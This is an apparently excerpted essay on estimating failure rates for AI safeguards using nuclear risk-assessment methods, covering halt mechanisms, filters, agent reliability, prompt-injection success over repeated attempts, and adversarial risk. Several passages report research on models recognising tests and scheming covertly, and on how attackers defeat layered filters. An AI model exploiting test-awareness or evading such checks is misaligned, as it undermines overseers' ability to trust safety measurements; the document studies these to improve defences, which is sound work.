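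*An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control* (Shorthill, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes BAHAMAS, an Idaho National Laboratory method that nuclear analysts can use to estimate how likely the software in digital reactor controls is to fail, without waiting for failures to occur. The analyst assigns a human error probability to each task that programmers carry out during development, allows for the quality of later reviews, and combines the results into a failure probability for the software. The method suits a permission system that people designed and reviewed, but it suits a neural network much less well because no programmer wrote the particular rule that led to a bad answer.

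### Halt mechanisms

A halt mechanism is a good candidate for a failure probability on demand, because it stands by until someone triggers it and then either stops the model in time or does not. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes one that the company built for its research systems. It tracks model workloads and stops their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

A monitoring system sends a job's identity to Control Room, OpenAI's control system. When the job next asks the model for output, the inference engine checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it does not. The delay before a refusal comes from a cache, a temporary store of earlier permissions, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the engines refuse all requests that depend on it. In November 2026, Control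 Room covered all of OpenAI's frontier research workloads.

The 35 seconds is a response time. To get a failure rate, OpenAI would have to count stop orders and the jobs that kept running past the limit. Real emergencies are too rare to supply enough data, but drills are easy to run. Ten drills a day for about 300 days without a failure would support a failure probability below 1 in 1,000, provided the drills covered the kinds of job that might need stopping and the software did not change much.

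As with a valve, the analyst needs a separate rate for each failure mode. Refusing requests when the control system breaks down makes a dangerous failure less likely but an unnecessary stop more likely. The 35 seconds are counted from the decision to intervene, so they exclude the time a monitor takes to detect a problem and the chance that it never does. Even if the halt always works, an agent that can send a message or delete a file in one second may do its damage before the halt takes effect.

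### Filters

A filter fails when it blocks a harmless request (a false positive) or passes a harmful one (a false negative). Developers can estimate the false-positive rate from live traffic by having people check a sample of blocked requests. The false-negative rate is much harder to estimate, because nobody has a list of the harmful requests that went through.

Developers therefore usually measure misses on a set of requests they already know to be harmful. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic tested filters on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts. Without the filters, 86% of the attempts succeeded. With them, 4.4% did, so the filters missed about one in twenty of the attempts that would otherwise have worked. The filters also raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

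Suppose that a filter with these error rates handles 100 million requests, and that one in 100,000 is harmful:

| | Blocked | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 950 | 50 |
| Harmless requests | 380,000 | About 99.6 million |

A reviewer would find about one harmful request in every 400 blocked, but would have to read about two million randomly chosen passed requests to find one miss. The developer can find misses faster by checking more of the requests that the filter scored as borderline, though this will not find harmful requests that it scored as clearly harmless.

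Both rates also depend on the filter's blocking threshold, since a stricter filter misses fewer harmful requests but blocks more harmless ones. A published error rate therefore applies only to one version of the filter, one threshold and one set of test requests, and an attacker who can keep rewriting a request will try versions outside that set.

### The model's own errors

When a task has a checkable answer, a developer can measure a model's error rate by asking it many questions and counting the wrong answers. The questions have to resemble those in real use, and the count depends on what the developer treats as one demand.

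*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions formed 136 families of four versions, with small differences in wording or layout, and every question was run six times. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. On average, they succeeded on 86% of families when they had to answer all four versions correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

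The drop is smaller than it would be if every answer were an independent trial:

| | One try | Four tries at one question, all right | The same, if tries were independent | All 16 tries in a family right | The same, if tries were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 83.5% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 69.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

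GPT-6.2 Astra nearly always gave the same result when asked the same question again. A tester would therefore learn very little more from asking one question a thousand times than from asking it four times. Changing the question slightly was more informative. Kelly and colleagues found that failing one question in a family only weakly predicted failure on the others, so for most purposes an analyst should measure exposure in distinct questions, not runs.

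These scores don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers kept a question only if at least one model in an earlier group had got it wrong. Some questions are also hard for a careless person. The people who tried the original question in each family, without calculators or other tools, got 91% right, so the best models were already more reliable than one person on this kind of task.

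The error rate on the exam also depends heavily on what counts as part of the system and what counts as a failure. Gemini 4 Carbon's score for whole families fell from 80.5% to 63.1% when the researchers set it to reason less before answering. The weights were the same, so anyone reporting an error rate has to specify the setting as well as the model. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of the time, and counting those refusals as correct would raise its score from 63.0% to 67.4%. A refusal is a failure for someone who wants an answer, but an analyst studying misuse may consider it the right outcome.

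A developer could measure a deployed system's error rate by drawing a random sample of requests each week and having people grade the answers. If 20 out of 10,000 answers were wrong, the rate would be 0.2%, with a 90% interval from about 0.13% to 0.29%. This would work for errors that a grader can recognise. Errors in a long legal argument or a large program are harder to find, and they will often matter more.

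### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

An agent works through a task in many steps, so its errors need a different measure of exposure than errors in single answers. Running time is hard to compare across agents because a fast agent and a slow one may take very different times to do the same work. METR instead measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds on 50% of attempts.

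Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents fail at a constant rate per minute of this human time, as radioactive atoms decay at a constant rate. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The horizon for a success rate p is ln(p) ÷ ln(q) times the horizon for q, so the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, were 15 minutes for the 80% horizon and 59 minutes for the 50% horizon, a ratio of 0.25. Ord thought this close enough given the noise in the data. He suggested that a task might consist of many small steps and fail if any step fails.

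The hypothesis would have been convenient for a fault tree because it gives an agent something like a pump's failure rate per hour. An analyst could measure that rate on tasks of moderate length and use it to calculate the agent's reliability on very short or very long ones. If the hypothesis held, an agent that completes one-hour tasks 50% of the time should complete 52-second tasks 99% of the time.

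In January 2026 Gus Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution,

S(t) = e^(−(t/λ)^κ)

where λ sets the time scale. If κ is 1, the failure rate is constant. Below 1 it falls as the task goes on, and above 1 it rises. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. The following month Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate.

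METR's own curve, the log-logistic, fits about as well as the Weibull. The choice makes little difference near a 50% success rate but a large one at high reliability. The table uses plausible parameters for an agent with a one-hour horizon:

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | 99.9% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 19 minutes | 52 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Log-logistic, slope 1 | 15 minutes | 36 seconds | 4 seconds |
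| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 9 minutes | 3 seconds | 0.07 seconds |

In Ord's comparison of the fitted curves, the Weibull's 99% horizon was a twentieth of the log-logistic's, and he concluded that such horizons are "deeply uncertain". METR's test suite had 170 tasks, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the horizons, acknowledges that this was too few to measure a 95% horizon with confidence. Hamilton estimates that testers would need more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks to tell the curves apart at failure rates near 1 in 10,000.

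Tasks also differ in difficulty, a problem that adding more of them would not solve. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of ten minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of ten hours. The agent fails at a constant rate on each task. Among hour-long tasks, it completes 93% of the easy ones and under 2% of the hard ones, so nearly all its successes are on easy tasks. The combined curve then looks as if the agent became more reliable as it went along. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote.

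Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that a falling curve of this kind is compatible with a constant, falling or rising failure rate within each task. Running each task more than once can help distinguish these cases. If the failure rate is constant, two runs at a task of length t should both succeed as often as one run at a task of length 2t succeeds. Zhao applied this idea to METR's data and found no evidence that the rate falls within a task. For nine of ten leading models in the newer data, his main analysis suggested a rising rate. When he kept only tasks whose length METR had measured by timing people, none of the ten results was clear.

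Even this reading assumes that the first ten minutes of an hour-long task are as hard as a ten-minute task. Ruiqi Zhao tested that assumption with chains of simple arithmetic. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, worked through 100 chains eight times each at lengths of 24 and 48 steps, with the same first 24 steps in both versions. The model got all of those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. In a later experiment, the failure rate over steps 19 to 24 rose from 1.8% to 13.4% when the task was longer.

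Most of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens (the word fragments that models read). A second open model also did worse on the longer task. The models were small and the problems artificial, so the size of the effect may be different for leading agents. But the experiments show that a step's failure rate can depend on the task around it. An analyst who measures steps separately and multiplies their success rates could badly overestimate how often an agent completes the whole task.

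When the model in the experiment started steps 25 to 48 as a new task, with the correct value from step 24, its failure rate fell back to about that of a short task. A developer who can verify an agent's intermediate results can therefore probably use short-task error rates with more confidence.

### Estimating outputs too rare to observe

The outputs that matter most for a catastrophe may occur once in a billion requests, too rarely for a tester to observe them directly. Researchers have tried to estimate such probabilities from a model's behavior on far fewer requests.

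*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested estimation methods on small language models, using outputs with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. One method, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the output, then corrects for the search finding such inputs more often than normal. It counts each success as p(x) ÷ q(x) instead of 1, where p(x) is the normal probability of an input x and q(x) is its probability under the search. Another method fits a curve to the model's internal scores for its possible outputs and estimates the probability from the curve's tail. Importance sampling gave better estimates than curve fitting, and both were better than ordinary random sampling.

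But the tester must know p(x) to use the correction. Wu and Hilton could calculate it because they had defined the distribution of inputs, but nobody can calculate the probability that a member of the public will type a particular paragraph.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, avoided this by working from a sample of requests. For each request they estimated the probability that the model would produce a given harmful behaviour, which might be far too small to see in a few tries. They then looked at how the largest of these probabilities grew as they added requests. It followed a regular pattern, which can be written as

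ln(p_m) ≈ ln(p_n) × (n ÷ m)^c

where p_n is the highest probability expected among n requests, p_m is the highest among a larger number m, and c is a constant that the tester estimates from the sample.

Suppose that the worst of 1,000 test requests has a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing the behaviour. The prediction for the worst of a million requests depends heavily on c:

| c | Chance that the worst of a million requests produces the behaviour |
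|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.7% |
| 1/3 | 6% |
| 1/2 | 42% |

A model that looks safe in testing could therefore misbehave soon after release, and a tester might be able to predict this. Jones and colleagues made forecasts across up to three orders of magnitude in the number of requests. For misuse, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Many inputs to WASH-1400 were about as precise.

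The method works only if the test requests come from the same population as the later ones and the tail keeps its shape. If a model has a hidden trigger, such as a phrase that makes it write insecure code, and the sample doesn't include it, the largest probabilities in the sample will show no sign of it. People who deliberately search for bad outputs also change the population. Extrapolating by three orders of magnitude would take a developer from a thousand requests to a million, which a popular system may receive in minutes.

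### A verdict on each part

The table applies to one version of each part, in one setting:

| Part | What counts as a failure | Exposure | Could it have a measured rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | The job stops | GPU-hours | Yes, about as well as a pump |
| Chips, silent corruption | A wrong result with no alarm | GPU-hours | Partly, since some cases go unnoticed |
| Serving software | A request gets no answer | Changes and upgrades | Yes, roughly |
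| Access controls | A decision breaks the written rule | Distinct situations | Only for the situations tested |
| Halt mechanism | A job runs past the time limit | Stop orders and drills | Yes, if someone counts the drills |
| Filter, false positives | It blocks a harmless request | Ordinary requests | Yes |
| Filter, false negatives | It passes a harmful request | Known harmful requests | Only for a fixed set of requests |
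| Model, checkable answers | A wrong answer | Distinct questions | Yes |
| Agent, long tasks | The task is not completed | Tasks of a similar kind | Yes near 50% success, not near 99.9% |
| Model, rare specified outputs | The output appears | Sampled requests | By extrapolation, over a limited range |
| Model, harmful tendencies | Often disputed | Opportunities, mostly unknown | No |

### Why harmful tendencies are different

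A harmful tendency is a disposition to do something dangerous, such as deceiving the developer or gaining unauthorised access. It fails the test for a component because there is often no agreed specification that the behaviour violates. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for the British nuclear regulator, concludes that the general lack of specified behaviour and the opacity of AI decisions make hazard analysis very difficult. It recommends analysing the whole system around the AI before the AI itself.

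A pump causes trouble when it pumps too little or at the wrong time, but an AI model can also cause harm by being good at something. Jackson and colleagues describe the PRA for AI framework as a way to look for hazards from competence as well as incompetence. If a model writes excellent attack software for a criminal, a maintenance engineer would have no malfunction to record.

Exposure is just as difficult to measure. The denominator should count only the occasions when the model could have done the harmful thing and had some reason to. Suppose that one request in 10,000 offers such an occasion, and that the model does the harmful thing every time. It would still have a 74% chance of passing 3,000 ordinary tests. Testers can create occasions artificially and measure how often the model does the harmful thing. This gives a valid rate for the artificial occasions, as long as the model does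 not recognise them as tests. The analyst still has to guess how often real occasions occur and how closely they resemble the artificial ones.

Failures of this kind may also depend on one another much more than wrong answers do. If a model has learned to hide its mistakes, it may do so in thousands of conversations on the same day, all because of one fault, as with the misconfigured load balancer. The list of tendencies can also grow with each generation of models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) acknowledges that new complexity at each level of capability makes it hard to argue for an AI model's safety as rigorously as for an aircraft or a nuclear plant.

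### Failure records without exposure

AI has no obvious equivalent of the shared databases that nuclear analysts use. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database gather reports of harm, mainly from the news. These reports can help analysts list accident sequences, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from them because the collections do not record how many requests each system handled without harm. A rise in reports might mean that systems have become more dangerous, that more people are using them or that journalists are paying more attention.

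Developers' own notices also often omit the share of requests that failed. When BTW Media reported on one OpenAI outage, the company had listed 18 affected components but had not given the share of requests that failed or the number of customers affected. OpenAI did publish such shares in its notice for December 2024.

Developers probably have the missing denominators, since they charge many customers by usage. A company could release the model version and the number of requests and graded errors without revealing any conversation. It might hesitate to give competitors its traffic figures, but American utilities addressed a similar concern by sending their records to a body that publishes only averages.

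Pooling failure records would be useful soonest for chips, halt mechanisms and access controls, which change more slowly than models and work in similar ways at different companies. A year of shared records on the models themselves might describe versions that nobody still uses, but it would at least show how much error rates differ between versions.

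## Failure rates when someone is searching for the failure

Shared records would count failures over the demands that happened to arise. This works for emergency pumps because nobody times a pipe break to coincide with a pump outage. An attacker can wait for a safeguard to be out of order, and can also choose the wording of a request and which safeguard to test. The same filter can therefore fail rarely in ordinary use and much more often under attack.

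### Random and chosen demands

Suppose that a safeguard fails on input x with probability p(x), and that x makes up a share w(x) of ordinary demands. A random demand comes from a process that takes no account of p(x), so the failure rate is the average

Σ w(x) × p(x)

A chosen demand comes from someone who picks the input x to make the safeguard fail. If an attacker knew everything about the safeguard, the failure rate would be the highest p(x) of any input they could use, however rare that input is in ordinary use. Real attackers know less, so their success rate is usually between the average and the maximum p(x).

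Take a filter that always passes one harmful request in 1,000 and always blocks the rest. Its average is 0.001 and its maximum is 1. Someone who sends k harmful requests picked at random gets at least one through with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 0.001, this is 63% after 1,000 independent tries and 95% after 3,000. It is the 3/n rule from the attacker's side.

The formula can be wrong in either direction. Sending one blocked request 1,000 times achieves nothing, because this filter always gives the same answer to the same request. But if each refusal let the attacker rule out half of the remaining possibilities, about ten tries would find the one weak request among 1,000. The figure of 1 in 1,000 therefore depends on both the filter and the people sending it requests, so an analyst can't apply it to a different attacker.

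### The dispute over bioterrorism

Terrorism analysts argued about this problem long before AI developers faced it. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security published an assessment of 28 biological agents that terrorists might release. Its event tree began with how often a terrorist group would start an attack, and experts supplied probabilities for the terrorists' choices.

The National Research Council, part of the American national academies and unrelated to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reviewed the assessment in 2008. It found mathematical mistakes, but its deeper complaint was that the department had treated terrorists' choices as random events. The Council wrote that the probability that an intelligent adversary will choose a course of action "should be an output of analysis, not an input". It wanted analysts to derive the choice from what the attacker wants and can see.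 It also wanted the tree's stage for repeated attacks removed, because the first attack would change every assumption behind the calculation. It advised the department not to base decisions on the assessment until it had fixed these faults.

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defended the use of attack probabilities. They worked with the formula

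Risk = P(attack) × P(success given attack) × consequence

and argued that every probability depends on what the analyst knows, for reactors as much as for terrorists. An analyst can estimate the chance of an attack given today's defences, and estimate it again when the defences change. The alternative to numbers is usually words, and words can be worse. In 1951 American intelligence officers called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility", and it turned out that the odds they had in mind ranged from 20% to 80%. Ezell and colleagues did concede that it is next to impossible to tell whether terrorists have noticed a new defence. They suggested showing decision-makers the risk before and after the adjustment side by side.

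Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that publishing an estimate can make it wrong. Terrorists who read a ranking of likely attacks may avoid the ones at the top, where they expect strong defences. Keeping the ranking secret does not solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research.

In the main example, an attacker can choose plan A, which would succeed with probability 0.3, or plan B, which would succeed with probability 0.6. If successful, either plan would kill a million people if nobody had prepared for it. The defender can cut the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or from both plans to 200,000 each. An attacker with no further information would choose B, so in a conventional analysis all the defences go there. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work, they switch to A in the 40%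 of cases where it would not. Defending only against B then saves 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the defences saves 576,000.

Brown and Cox also give the attacker's choices for two other cases, from which the expected deaths follow:

| What the attacker can find out beforehand | Deaths if the defender protects only B | Deaths if the defender splits the defences |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
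| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether A and B would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

A defender who does not know which row applies can split the defences, the option with the less severe worst case. Brown and Cox recommend choosing by worst case, an approach called robust optimization, though here it doubles the expected deaths if the attacker learns nothing. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, had reached a similar but more general result. Against chance, a defender should concentrate spending where it does most good, but against an adversary it should spread spending to protect the most vulnerable sites.

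Success rates from past attacks can also be a poor guide to future ones. Brown and Cox invent a record in which attacks of type A succeeded 46% of the time and those of type B only 11%. Type A had the higher rate because skilled attackers mostly chose it, while unskilled ones mostly chose B. Within each group, B worked about twice as often as A (91% against 50% for the skilled, 10% against 5% for the unskilled). A defender who relied on the overall rates and strengthened the defences against A could push everyone towards B, roughly doubling each group's success rate. An AI developer's logs could mislead in the same way, because they show which attackers tried what under the old safeguards.

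The two sides disagreed less than their language suggests. The Council said that event trees alone were insufficient and recommended using other models alongside them. Ezell and colleagues agreed that a new defence requires new probabilities. In the example of plans A and B, an analyst who knew what the attacker could find out could assign 0.4 and 0.6 to the branches of an ordinary event tree and get the right answer. Brown and Cox refute the use of a fixed probability by an analyst who has not modelled the attacker's choice.

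Modelling that choice is hard. The Council offered three ways to do it, including a decision tree drawn from the terrorist's point of view and a model in which the defender invests, the attacker observes and responds, and the defender then limits the damage. Standard game theory looks for a pair of strategies that neither side would want to change, and usually assumes that each side knows the other's aims and options. Adversarial risk analysis, which *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* describes as a hybrid of game theory and risk analysis, drops that assumption, so the analyst needs other grounds for estimating what the attacker wants and knows. For AI misuse there is little evidence to go on, and it may become outdated. Jackson and colleagues point out that the existing frameworks for quantifying cyber risk were designed for human attackers whose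 characteristics stay fairly stable, and AI is changing what attackers can do.

### How AI safeguards hold up over many attempts

Developers have better data on the second factor in the formula, the chance that an attack succeeds once someone tries it. Much of it concerns prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that an AI agent will read, hoping that the agent will obey them. Anthropic publishes success rates by number of attempts. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes its figures for the first three models below. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.6, which was operating a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, from VentureBeat. The last column applies the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k to the rate for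 one attempt:

| Model | One attempt | Several attempts | Several attempts, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63.0% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Over 99.9% |

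In every row, repeated attempts raise the success rate a great deal, but by less than the formula predicts. Some test scenarios are much harder than others, so the early successes use up the easy ones and later attempts fall mostly on the hard ones. Learning raises the success rate of later attempts, but the totals cannot separate the two effects, so the shortfall does not show that the attackers failed to learn. Analysts should measure the rate at the number of attempts that matters. Opus 4.5's rate nearly doubled between the tenth attempt and the hundredth, so even after 100 attempts it had not reached its maximum.

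Repeating a harmful request can expose failures even without an attack. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2, a small model from 2023. An AI judge found no harmful answers when each request was sent once, but when each was sent 100 times, it found at least one harmful answer for 25 of the 50. If all the requests were equally likely to succeed, that would mean a rate of about 0.7% per reply, and a single round of 50 would show no failures 71% of the time. Some of the replies were incoherent, so the judge may have counted too many as harmful.

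Evidence on attackers who learn is mixed. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), an AI attacker got ten turns against a monitored model and could see whether each earlier attempt had worked. In early experiments, it did no better than ten independent repeats of its first turn would have. The researchers then used an automated search to improve the attacker's instructions, which raised its success rate on a single turn from 20% to 26%. That attacker gained more from preparation than from feedback during the attack, though a more capable one might well use the feedback better.

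The setting can matter more than either. In the test that Schneier quotes, 0.5% of single attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded. According to VentureBeat, an adaptive attacker in a coding environment succeeded 7.03% of the time, or 2.09% with safeguards, and professional testers working through a web browser succeeded about 31% of the time before safeguards. All 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 failed in one coding environment, but in the setting shown in the table, attacks succeeded within 200 attempts 57.1% of the time, even with safeguards. These tests differ in several ways, so the gaps do not measure the effect of adaptation alone, but they do show that a model has no single "prompt injection rate".

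Newer models are clearly better at resisting prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 shows that model matching or beating Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it reports. By the 3/n rule, 129 clean scenarios put the failure rate below about 2.3% if future attacks resemble those in the test, but attackers are free to try different ones. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, argues that a run of 6,000 failed attempts gave no guarantee against someone with a more sophisticated approach. If those attempts had been random demands, they would support a failure rate below 1 in 2,000.

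### Optimization pressure without an attacker

Optimization pressure, meaning any search or training process that favours behaviour scoring well on a measure, can find a safeguard's weak points even if nobody intends harm. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless replies as harmful. If a tester collects 100 harmless replies to each request and counts the request as a failure if any reply is marked harmful, the judge's mistakes alone produce a failure rate of 63%.

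Nguyen and colleagues' results show how large such errors can become. For one of the eight attacks they tested, they generated four replies to each request and counted a success if any reply lacked the usual phrases of refusal. By this measure, the attack succeeded in 144 of 150 cases. An AI judge that also assessed whether the reply was specific and convincing counted four successes. The researchers examined 50 of the selected replies from one model and found that 31 only restated the request. Changing the number and arrangement of attempts also moved one attack from 32 percentage points ahead of another to 50 points behind it.

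Those errors made the model look more dangerous than it was. Training against a safety test can make a model look safer than it is, because it rewards changes that improve the score even if they do not make the model safer. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from its user. On tests unlike those used in training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test. The researchers found evidence that this awareness made covert actions rarer and that its absence made them more common, and they could not rule out that it accounted for part of the improvement. The reduction in actual use may therefore be smaller than the thirtyfold reduction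 in the tests, by an amount the tests cannot measure.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests, so it trained an AI attacker to find new weaknesses and used it to make later models more robust. This is a sensible way to improve a model, but the attacker's success rate then mostly measures how well the training worked against that attacker. To get a failure rate for the fault tree, a developer needs a different attacker that was not used in training.

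Models can often recognise a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. A model that recognises a test when asked may not behave differently in one, and the models in this study are old. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) still lists, among the limitations of its assessment, that models' awareness of being tested may be more common than the company believes.

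The effect on a measured rate is simple to work out. If a model recognises a share r of tests and never misbehaves in those, then

measured rate = (1 − r) × real rate

If r is 0.9, the real failure rate is ten times the measured one. Only 300 of 3,000 clean tests are then informative, so they support an upper bound on the failure rate of 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000. Running more tests of the same kind narrows the statistical interval around the wrong rate. The developer would do better to make tests harder to recognise or, for common failures, to grade a random sample of real work and compare its failure rate with the rate in tests.

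### Measuring the cost of defeating a safeguard

Since a failure rate depends on the attacker, some testers measure how much an attacker has to spend instead. In July 2026 FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, did this for the safeguards of four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks the models by what it would cost to get each one to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The testers broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but did not break those of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A customer can use this ranking without knowing anything about the attackers. For the latter two models, though, the test gives only a lower limit on the cost, and that limit depends on how much the testers were prepared to spend.

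Failure rates can also be measured per hour of expert effort. Sharma and colleagues, whose filters missed about one in twenty machine-written attacks, also had people attack an early version for more than 3,000 hours by their estimate. Nobody found a single approach that worked across most of the harmful questions. Treating the hours as independent gives an upper bound of one such discovery per 1,000 hours of similar effort. This bound helps estimate how long a safeguard might last against people like the testers, but it is much less informative about a more skilled group or one that uses AI to search.

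These measures fit into a tree in different places:

| Measure | Possible use in the tree | What the analyst still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate after k attempts | A branch probability for attackers like the testers | How many attempts real attackers make, and how skilled they are |
| Cost to defeat | A threshold that separates attackers who fail from those who succeed | The share of attackers who would pay that much |
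| Expert hours without a defeat | An upper bound on defeats per hour of effort | How much effort attackers put in, and whether it resembles the testers' |

None of them gives a single failure probability like a pump's. Defeating a system also takes effort mainly the first time. Once someone has published a working method, the next attacker needs almost no effort, and every copy of the system is exposed until the developer repairs it. All the later breaches have a common cause, in the sense used for diesels.

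The number of tries an attacker needs also combines differently from failure probabilities. Suppose two filters each pass one harmful request in 1,000, independently. A random harmful request gets past both once in a million, so an attacker who sees only whether a request got past both filters needs about a million tries. But if the attacker can tell which filter blocked a request, and can combine what defeats one with what defeats the other, each filter takes only about 1,000 tries. The total is then about 2,000, because the tries are added, whereas an AND gate in a fault tree multiplies the probabilities. Developers can therefore make layered filters more effective by not revealing which one blocked a request, although similar secrecy would not affect how often a pump fails.

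An analyst can still keep the tree by splitting attackers into types:

P(breach given attack) = Σ P(attacker of type j) × P(success given type j)

If 90% of attackers make one attempt and 10% make fifteen, the published rates for Opus 5 give a breach probability of 0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 2.0% = 0.38%. The 10% who make fifteen attempts account for more than half of it. With the same model and safeguards, the probability would nearly triple, to 1.1%, if half of all attackers made fifteen attempts.

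## How often accidents and attacks begin

Breach probabilities like these are conditional on an attack. To convert them into breaches per year, an analyst also needs to know how often attacks begin. In the formula for an accident sequence, only f, the frequency of the initiating event, is a rate per year, and any error in it changes the result by the same proportion.

### Counting disturbances at reactors

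American plants have to report unplanned shutdowns, so the rates of common disturbances come from counting. Johnson and Ma (2023), in *Initiating Event Rates at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, describe how engineers read each report and keep only unplanned shutdowns of running commercial reactors. They measure exposure in reactor critical years, meaning years with the chain reaction running. Johnson and Ma (2024), in *Analysis of Loss-of-Offsite-Power Events 2023 Update*, do the same for losses of outside power, and Idaho National Laboratory's *Initiating Event Data Sheet* (2007) covers some rarer events:

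| Initiating event | Events and exposure | Rate per reactor critical year |
|---|---|---|
| General transient, boiling water reactors | 173 in 317 years, 2011–2020 | 0.56 |
| General transient, pressurized water reactors | 126 in 300 years, 2016–2020 | 0.43 |
| Loss of outside power | 32 in 1,362 years, 2009–2023 | 0.024 |
| Very small coolant leak | 2 in 2,635 years, 1992–2020 | 0.00095 |
| Total loss of the water that cools safety equipment | None in 1,282 years, 1988–2002 | 0.0004 |
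| Large pipe break, pressurized water reactors | Expert judgement | 0.0000013 |

A general transient is a shutdown whose cause does not directly affect heat removal. The rate for the event that never happened follows the usual convention of counting zero occurrences as half an event.

American reactors now lose outside power about once in 43 years of running, whereas WASH-1400 assumed once in five years. Replacing the diesel example's rate of once a decade with the current rate would cut the frequency of core damage by about three-quarters. But the rate varies between plants. In the curve that Johnson and Ma fitted, the middle 90% of plants range from about 0.0014 to 0.07 losses a year, a factor of 50.

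Outages have also tended to last longer since 1997. Weather caused 16% of the losses in 1987–2008 and 33% in 2009–2023. Johnson and Ma put the mean recovery time at more than 44 hours after a weather-related loss, compared with 3.6 hours after a grid failure. The event tree also uses the probability that power returns in time, so an analyst who updated only the frequency would make the plant look safer than it is.

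Some of the counted events are not independent. The 2009–2023 record contains 43 losses, including those at reactors that were already shut down, but 13 of them happened on six occasions when one incident cut off several reactors at the same site. The record therefore contains 36 separate occasions.

Analysts also have to choose which years to count. Johnson and Ma look for a period when the rate seems steady, which for very small leaks starts in 1992. This excludes three of the five leaks since 1988, and including them would nearly double the rate. The choice is defensible, because if the rate had been steady since 1988, there would be only about a 1% chance of three or more of the five leaks falling in the first four years. Even so, the judgement about which years resemble the present affects the estimate as much as the number of leaks does.

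### Pipe breaks and earthquakes

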